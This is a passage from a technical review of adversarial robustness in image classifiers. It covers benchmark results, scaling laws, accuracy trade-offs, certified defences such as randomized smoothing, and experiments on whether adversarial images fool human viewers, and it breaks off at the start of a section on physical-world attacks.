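RobustBench has tracked progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The table shows some of the leading networks it lists. WideResNets are ResNets with more filters in each layer, and the two numbers in their names give depth and width.

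| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

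The first row shows the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the last shows the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose by 15 points between the first two rows and by only 8 between 2020 and 2024. The use of extra images is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robustness requires more examples than clean accuracy does. Most of these images now come from diffusion models, which can produce as many as a developer will pay for.

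One entry, MeanSparse, appeared to do better but lost its advantage when retested. It takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its inner features. Applied to the network in the last row, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* still lists as the record. But the operation also distorts the slopes that attacks use. When testers replaced the operation's slopes with smooth approximations, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench made a similar correction for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and the best figure there is now 42.66%.

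The best confirmed result on CIFAR-10 is therefore 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first.

Progress on ImageNet has been faster. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, and 83.9% on clean images. The best earlier network they list reached 59.6%. *VanillaBench* does not include their result, and its ImageNet record is 62.12%, set by another MeanSparse network.

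The 71.0% came from a vision transformer with a billion weights, trained on about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of these pictures have no class label, so the network learned to match each altered picture with its caption, much as CLIP does. To save computation, the researchers first trained it with a two-step attack on pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, then much more briefly with a three-step attack on larger pictures. Training took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record holder, and would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

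Their smaller experiments help separate the effects of network size and data. On standard ImageNet, moving from a large transformer to a huge one raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points. On an ImageNet collection ten times larger, with longer training, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. Switching to the larger collection with the same network and length of training raised accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1% and clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, more data had not made ordinarily trained networks harder to attack, so more data seems to improve resistance mainly when the training includes attacks.

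### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation alone could take robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, in more than 200 runs. They then fitted a formula for the loss of a network with *N* weights that has seen *D* different images:

L(*N*, *D*) = A/*N*^α + B′/*D*^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the collection grows. The third, E′, remains however large both become. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by a score called FID, which is zero when generated and real images are statistically alike:

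B′ = B(1 + FID)^*v* and E′ = E(1 + FID)^*u*

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated A, B, E, α and β from networks trained on their best images, and *u* and *v* from networks trained on three lower-quality sets. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets they had left out of the fit.

The formula helps developers decide how to divide computation, which grows in proportion to *N* times *D*, between a larger network and more images. For high-quality images, the best network size and the best number of images both grow roughly with the square root of the budget, so a hundred times more computation should go into a network about ten times larger and about ten times more images. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about a point with the same amount of computation.

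The formula also predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy. With perfect images, E is about 0.48, which the researchers convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their own record network took slightly more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve to almost a billion times as much computation.

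Over that distance, the choice of formula matters a great deal, because a loss that approaches a floor and one that keeps falling very slowly can look the same over the range of the experiments. The researchers' second formula, which treats image quality differently, gave an E of 0.52 instead of 0.48. That difference is almost as large as the whole improvement the first formula predicts beyond 10²⁵ operations, from 0.53 to 0.48. The fit also covers only one family of networks and one training method. A more efficient method could change the 10³⁰ estimate by many orders of magnitude, and the researchers argue that progress will have to come from better algorithms and designs.

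Evidence since then is thin. The CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024, which could mean that further gains require very large resources or that few teams have tried. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues saw no levelling off with up to five billion training samples. However, their perturbation budget was half that used on CIFAR-10, and their accuracy of 71% is still well below the level where a similar ceiling would show. The trends that Zimmerli and colleagues found cannot be used to confirm or revise this ceiling, because they concern visible changes instead of gradient attacks.

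### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some of the attacked images are impossible to label correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

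On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly. Assuming they would also correctly label all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example when a horse now looked like another animal. The others no longer showed any clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

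Attacks on a highly robust network sometimes succeed only by changing what the picture shows. This weakens the benchmark's assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the right answer. If a classifier kept the original label for such a picture, the benchmark would count it as correct even though people would choose a different label.

The 90% figure is less certain than its agreement with the scaling law suggests. The three people who labelled the images all worked on the project, and they saw only images that had already fooled the network. They also mislabelled at least a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The result does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them, because this attack targeted the network. Even if all 727 images are impossible to label, they explain only about a quarter of the network's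 errors under attack.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean and robust accuracy rose together in successive CIFAR-10 records because developers used larger networks and more images. Comparing a robust network with the same design trained without adversarial training shows a trade-off between the two. *VanillaBench* made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The last two columns give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first for all matched models and then only for those with a published accuracy for exactly the same design.

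| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

For about half of the models, the comparison uses a related design instead of the same one, so the largest loss in the table is partly due to the matching. The averages also include many older models. The WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 has a clean accuracy of 93.25%, only about two points below the 95.34% of the ordinary network that *VanillaBench* compares it with. But that ordinary network is smaller, and the robust one was trained with 50 million extra images. An ordinary network of the same size trained with the same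 images might do better than 95.34%, so two points may understate the loss of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is larger when robust networks are compared with the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly and the most robust network 93.68%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model in the comparison scores 91.0%, seven points more than the billion-weight robust transformer. Differences in design and adversarial training both contribute to these gaps, but a developer who chose the robust model would still give up that much accuracy.

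Tsipras and colleagues proved that some conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is unavoidable in their model of the data. The benchmark results are consistent with that, but they can't prove that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. The loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet has shrunk over time. Robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on clean images, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%.

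### The cost under natural variation

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling some kinds of natural variation. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) trace this to spurious features, which appear alongside a class in the training images but aren't part of the object, such as grass behind a cow.

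They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from several features with weights *w*. If *s*² is its average squared error on unaltered inputs, its average squared error under the worst attack within a budget ε is

*c*₂*s*² + (*c*₁*s* + ε‖*w*‖)²

where *c*₁ is about 0.80 and *c*₂ about 0.36. The norm of the weights depends on the attack. It is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of their sizes, ‖*w*‖₁, for an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training therefore accepts a somewhat larger error on unaltered inputs in return for weights with a smaller norm.

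Suppose one feature measures the cow and another the grass, and the two are always equal in the training pictures. A model can give the cow a weight of 1 and ignore the grass, or give each a weight of 0.5, and its predictions on these pictures will be the same. But the weights' ℓ2 norm is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an ℓ2 attacker does less damage to the model that also uses the grass. If the grass feature is the negative of the cow feature on a beach, the two cancel and that model's score is zero.

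The weights sum to 1 in both cases, so using the grass brings no advantage against an ℓ∞ attack. But if the grass feature is always three times the cow feature, a weight of one third on the grass alone gives the same predictions and cuts the damage from the attack to a third.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared ordinary ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they replaced each picture's background with either one from the same class or a random one. A ResNet-50 trained against strong ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background no longer matched the class, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger drop than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. In another test, with birds pasted onto land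 or water, the counts were ten and six. These results agree with the theory, which predicts a weaker effect for ℓ∞ training.

They also report that accuracy on ObjectNet fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy, while accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by roughly the same proportion. They think this is because ObjectNet's varied backgrounds break the link between object and background, which corruptions leave intact.

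However, the share of its accuracy that a network keeps on a harder test set is a doubtful standard. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend to the odds of a correct answer, and on such a trend, less accurate networks keep a smaller share even if they are ordinary. Suppose a network scores 76% on ImageNet and 36% on ObjectNet. If the ratio between the odds on the two sets stays the same, a network that scores 60% on ImageNet will score 21% on ObjectNet. The share kept falls from 47% to 35% without any extra reliance on backgrounds. The tests with replaced backgrounds are better evidence because they change one known thing about the picture, though a less accurate network may be more sensitive to any disturbance.

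A further experiment, by Moayeri and colleagues, complicates the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues. They tinted the images of five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and those of the other five slightly green, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better an ordinarily trained network did under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A feature can therefore be hard for an attacker to reverse and still have nothing to do with the object. Adversarial training discourages the use of features that are easy to reverse, but it provides no way to distinguish an object from its background, such as a cow from the grass around it.

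Adversarial training does not worsen performance on every kind of natural variation. Taori and colleagues found a net gain on some renditions, and Zimmerli and colleagues report that adversarial training made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour.

### Perturbations left out of training

A network trained to resist one kind of perturbation is often much less robust to others. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that robustness drops sharply when the norm used for testing differs from the one used for training. For example, the billion-weight ImageNet transformer, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 70.4% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2, but only 46.7% under attacks with an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the total size of all the changes.

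The ℓ1 budget of 75 is small in total. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 adds up to about 2,361, or 31 times as much. But an attacker can use the ℓ1 budget to move 75 colour values across their whole range and leave the other 150,000 alone, a kind of change the network never saw in training. Scale still helped here, as a smaller transformer trained against the same ℓ∞ budget kept 47.9% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 23.9% under the ℓ1 attack.

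Models do worse when an attacker can choose among many kinds of change. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When each model was scored on the attack that lowered its accuracy most, the results were below random guessing. That outcome depends on the range of strengths tested, since very strong attacks can force it, but training against one small perturbation budget clearly doesn't produce general robustness.

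### Attempts to avoid the trade-off

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities, with, for example, 60% of the weight on the robust network and 40% on the ordinary one. An attacker can make the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds 0.4 to that class's combined probability. If the robust network's probability for the right class still exceeds its probability for every other class by more than 0.67, the combined model will be right, because 60% of that lead is more than 0.4. On an unaltered image where the robust network gives its top classes similar probabilities, the more accurate ordinary network can determine which class the combined model chooses.

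Combining a standard network with a robust one works to the extent that the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, a refined version that pairs a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16, reaches 95.19% clean accuracy on RobustBench and 69.71% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16, trained on the same number of generated images, reaches 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Combining the networks therefore gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, and the attacker still succeeds on more than a quarter of the images.

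*Generalist++* combines networks during training instead. It trains several copies of one network separately, for example one on unaltered images, one against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ2 attacks. Another copy keeps a running average of their weights. Each specialist periodically restarts from that average, which keeps the copies similar enough to average. The finished model is a single network, so it needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one. *Generalist++* reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, and between robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. But averaging can protect only against the kinds of attack for which a specialist was trained.

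### Proofs that follow the network's arithmetic

Apart from the theory, everything so far rests on attacks, which give only upper limits on robust accuracy. Lower limits require certificates.

The most direct way to certify an image is to calculate the range of values each number in the network can take. If each colour value can change by up to ε, simple arithmetic gives an interval for each number in the first layer, then the next, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

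The intervals grow too wide. Suppose two numbers in a layer are both equal to *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two intervals separately allows anything from −2 to 2. Over many layers, these overestimates add up until the proof fails even for images whose classification no attack can change. Developers can train a network to keep the intervals narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn.

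RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes one network with a proven robust accuracy, a five-layer model from 2020. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the proven figure is 32.24% and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between them. The model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The record network has no proven accuracy, but it scores more than twice as high under attack.

Proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Talluri cites a test set called SoundnessBench that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

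### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids following the arithmetic inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established it in 2019 as a way to certify robustness to ℓ2 perturbations. The method surrounds any classifier *f* with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Let *f* label every copy.
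3. Return the label with the most votes.

Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, the result of the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it.

The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. An attacker can change the vote only by moving enough of the cloud out of the region where *f* gives the winning label. For a given *p*, the vote falls fastest if that region ends at a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. In that case, a shift of length *r* reduces the winning label's share from *p* to

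Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

which reaches one half exactly when *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). For a region of any other shape, the share falls no faster, so the label is safe at least up to that distance.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error. Errors could lie much closer than this estimate, because a flat boundary is the most favourable shape for such a network. For the vote, it is the least favourable shape, so the formula gives a minimum distance. A single misclassified point close to the image can make an ordinary network fail but has practically no effect on a vote over the whole cloud.

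The network inside the vote only has to be accurate on average over randomly noisy images, and developers can train for this by adding noise to the training images. The vote turns this robustness to random noise into a guarantee against the worst case, although the network on its own may remain as easy to attack as before.

### How far the guarantee reaches

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16, more than twice RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is much weaker against an ℓ∞ attacker on a larger image. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, more than five times the certified distance. If every colour value changes by the same amount, a certificate of 1.16 covers changes of only up to 0.76/255.

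More noise gives a longer certified distance only if the network can still recognise the picture. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the distance if *p* stays at 0.99, but shortens it if *p* falls below 0.88. To certify a distance of 6.1 with *p* = 0.99, σ would have to be 2.6, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

Making the network more consistent on noisy copies does not solve the problem either. With σ = 0.5, certifying a distance of 6.1 would require the network to err on fewer than one in 10³³ noisy copies. Nobody could verify that rate, because testers have to estimate *p* from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931, which certifies a distance of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the distance is 1.91. Testing a hundred times as many copies therefore increases the certified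 distance by only about half, and every certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

The mismatch arises because an ℓ2 certificate covers the same distance in every direction, while an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move much farther in directions that change every colour value at once. As images grow, the ℓ2 length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation grows with the square root of the number of colour values, but the certified distance grows only if the network tolerates more noise.

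A certificate also does not show that the label is right, so certified accuracy counts only images that the vote labels correctly and whose certified distance is at least as large as the budget. A certificate does not cover fog, new viewpoints or rotations either, unless researchers build a vote over those changes, as Ruan and colleagues did for small camera movements. If a permitted perturbation really does turn a horse into another animal, as in some of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, a certificate at that budget would guarantee the wrong label for the perturbed image.

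## Experiments with human viewers

People who think a classifier could be both accurate and hard to attack usually point to human vision. They assume that small perturbations do not fool people, and several teams have tested this assumption since 2018.

Testing whether an image fools people requires a definition of human error. If the correct label is whatever people see, no image can fool them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, therefore treated the label of the unaltered photograph as correct. They kept the perturbations small enough that viewers with unlimited time would generally still give that label.

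### Perturbations made with ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants photographs for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so small changes in accuracy become measurable. Brief viewing also leaves the brain less time for feedback between its visual areas, and the networks in the study had no such feedback.

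The perturbations had an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, four times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed them on ten convolutional networks, with an extra first layer to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which preserved its size and texture but broke its alignment with the image. The inverted perturbations changed the labels of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

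People also made more errors with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another of the 2018 tests, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an airplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbations steered their choices as well as degrading the image.

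Time pressure may not explain the whole effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that such large perturbations may hide parts of the picture that distinguish the two animals.

Their main experiments used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit and about 390 participants in each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The three experiments differed in what they compared:

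- The photograph showed the named class, and one perturbation strengthened the networks' confidence in it while the other weakened it.
- The photograph showed something else, and one version had a perturbation towards the named class while the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- The two perturbations aimed at two different classes, and the question alternated between them.

Averaged over the perturbation budgets, participants chose the version that the networks favoured at a rate about 4 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and about 6 points above chance in the other two. In the third experiment, with a budget of only 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

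Such a bias is a much weaker effect than misclassification. When participants classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255. People and networks seem to respond to some of the same faint patterns, but people nearly always answer according to the object they can see.

Researchers dispute how much people and networks agree on adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can predict how machines will label these images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and variable, and that it fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They suspect that participants were guessing from superficial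 features such as colour. The images in these studies were mostly far more conspicuous than the ones Veerabadran and colleagues used. Veerabadran and colleagues' third experiment also answers part of the objection, because people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question. But someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like an elephant might still choose the one that is slightly greyer.

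### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations had much larger effects when researchers computed them on adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30, on images of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values between 0 and 1.

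Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Perturbations of length 30 from a ResNet-50 trained against an ℓ2 budget of 3 led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The perturbations had to be about twice as long to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second robust network.

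A change of length 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130), and random noise of that length does not disturb people. But spread evenly over the picture, it changes every colour value by almost 20/255, five times RobustBench's ImageNet budget. The effect on people also depends heavily on the direction of the change. Changes made with the robust network needed a length of only 9 to make people choose the intended animal 10% of the time, while blending in a real photograph of that animal took a length of 47.

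It is less clear whether these people were making errors. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that many of the altered pictures actually looked like the new animal. If so, the experiment mainly measures how far a photograph is from the boundary between two human categories. That distance is still much shorter than tests with random noise suggest.

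### Nobody has full access to a person

All these experiments use transfer attacks, in which researchers design the perturbations to fool neural networks and then show the altered images to people. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person, so people have never faced the kind of white-box attack that reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero.

The measured effect on people depends heavily on the surrogate network. At the same budget, switching from an ordinary ResNet-50 to a robust one raised the effect from almost nothing to about 90%. Tests with only the ordinary network would have suggested that people were nearly immune. A surrogate that resembles human vision more closely might reveal smaller perturbations that also work, so the human robustness measured so far is an upper limit.

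Estimating a single gradient by questioning a person directly would take roughly 150,000 queries, or more than 80 hours at one answer every two seconds. The person would also give labels instead of precise scores.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried a less demanding method. They collected 500 answers from each of 18 people, fitted a separate network to each person, and generated handwritten digits meant to make two people disagree in a chosen way. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than they had with the first round of images. When they did split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 percentage points more often. The digits were ambiguous to begin with, so the study provides little evidence about attacks on clear pictures.

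The closest experiment to a white-box attack on a biological visual system used a monkey. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. After each day's session, they refitted a network to the recordings and used it to compute perturbations for the next day. The effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

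The sites in the monkey's brain were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The brain sites may be more sensitive than these results suggest, because the researchers attacked them through an imperfect model but attacked the networks directly.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on three monkeys. Subtle changes to photographs strongly raised activity at chosen neural sites and disturbed the other recorded sites much less, although the effects were smaller than the team's model had predicted. Neither study tested whether the monkeys mistook one object for another. Recognition draws on many neurons, so a large change at a few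 sites does not necessarily change what the animal sees.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

Robust networks can guide researchers to images that change people's answers, but that does not mean that they draw the boundaries between categories where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images on which robust networks disagree. They used four ImageNet networks, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255, and made the images as follows:

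1. Choose two of the networks and assign each a different class from a list of eight, for example "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. Generate pictures with BigGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into images, and use an evolutionary search to find one that each network confidently assigns to its own class.
3. Repeat the search at least eight times from different starting points and keep the three images with the strongest disagreement.

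With six pairs of networks and 56 ways of assigning the classes, this produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each image. The table shows how often each predictor matched a participant's choice.

| Predictor | Images | Match with a participant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Built against that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
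| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Built against the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | All | 81.3% on average |

The four networks in the first row have to average about 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagree and every choice a participant makes matches exactly one of them. One network could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one network's preferences, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. In the real data, none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

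Ambiguity alone does not explain why the networks disagreed with participants. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On each of these images, one of the two robust networks preferred a class that no participant chose.

The 17 further networks give a fairer comparison because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. These networks matched people's choices 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. The images still favour people, since the researchers selected them for disagreement among robust networks and not among people. The 17 networks would also score lower on these images if they shared the robust networks' weaknesses. The 67.3% therefore measures performance on unusually difficult images and is weak evidence about performance on ordinary photographs.

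The study included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images that suggests it does. In that work, when a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Among the study's 17 networks, however, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement with people, although a moderate relationship could go undetected in a sample this small.

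Adversarial training aims to protect labels only within a small distance of each training photograph, so these results do not show that it failed at that aim. The generated images could lie farther from every photograph, where adversarial training does not directly constrain the category boundaries.

### Changes that people see and robust networks ignore

Robust networks can also make mistakes within the perturbation budget by keeping the same answer when it should change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change gives a picture a new meaning for people but the network keeps its old label.

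In one experiment, researchers altered MNIST digits to try to change which digit people saw. For each image, they looked for the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, then altered the original towards it. One version of the attack changed only a few pixels, typically 25 out of 784. Another changed any number of pixels by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

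The last two columns of the table cover only images for which people changed their answer, and show how often the networks' output matched the new answer.

| Change to the digit | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary network agrees with people | Five robust networks agree with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% to 19% |
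| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% to 27% |

In every row, the ordinary network agreed with people more often than any of the robust networks did. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen images, but a further experiment supports the result. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly large perturbations, the networks became harder to attack in the usual sense but agreed with people less often on these images.

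A robustness certificate does not prevent this kind of error. One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the automatic attack had altered by that amount, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people saw a different digit.

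Such a network can still score well on the standard test because MNIST digits are tidy. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and remains one after changes of up to 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such clues overly robust features, the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

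These experiments used very large perturbation budgets, since 0.4 corresponds to 102/255. For photographs, the evidence is mostly individual examples, along with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label after an attack at 8/255.

### What a fixed pixel budget misses

A pixel budget measures how much the numbers in an image change, regardless of how the change affects its meaning. Replacing a small object that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph might change each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 17. Changing every colour value in the photograph by about 11/255 gives the same length. Replacing the object gives the picture a new subject, while the change to the whole photograph, if random, looks like faint noise.

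Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using a perturbation of length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change up to that length will label the pineapple a goldfinch. If it ignores only smaller changes, it has no guarantee against harmless changes of that length.

Setting a separate perturbation budget for each image would solve only part of the problem. The largest safe budget is the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently, and many harmless changes exceed that distance. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change most of its pixels without changing what people see in it.

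An ideal measure of distance would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to every other picture of a goldfinch than to a picture of anything else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone who had the measure could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

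## Tests on real objects and products

Most of the attacks in earlier sections changed an image file and passed it straight to the classifier. Someone who wants to fool a car's classifier usually has to change an object instead. The car's camera photographs it from angles, at distances and in light that the attacker doesn't control, so natural variation makes the attack harder. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which perturbations computed for one image stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint or lighting. One of those studies, from 2017, concluded that such attacks were not a concern for self-driving cars.

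### Perturbations that survive a change of view

Athalye and colleagues got around this obstacle by searching for a perturbation that works on average over many views. They used expectation over transformation, the technique that also broke the randomised defences. The search maximises

E over *t* ( log P( target | *t*(*x*′) ) − λ · distance( *t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*) ) )

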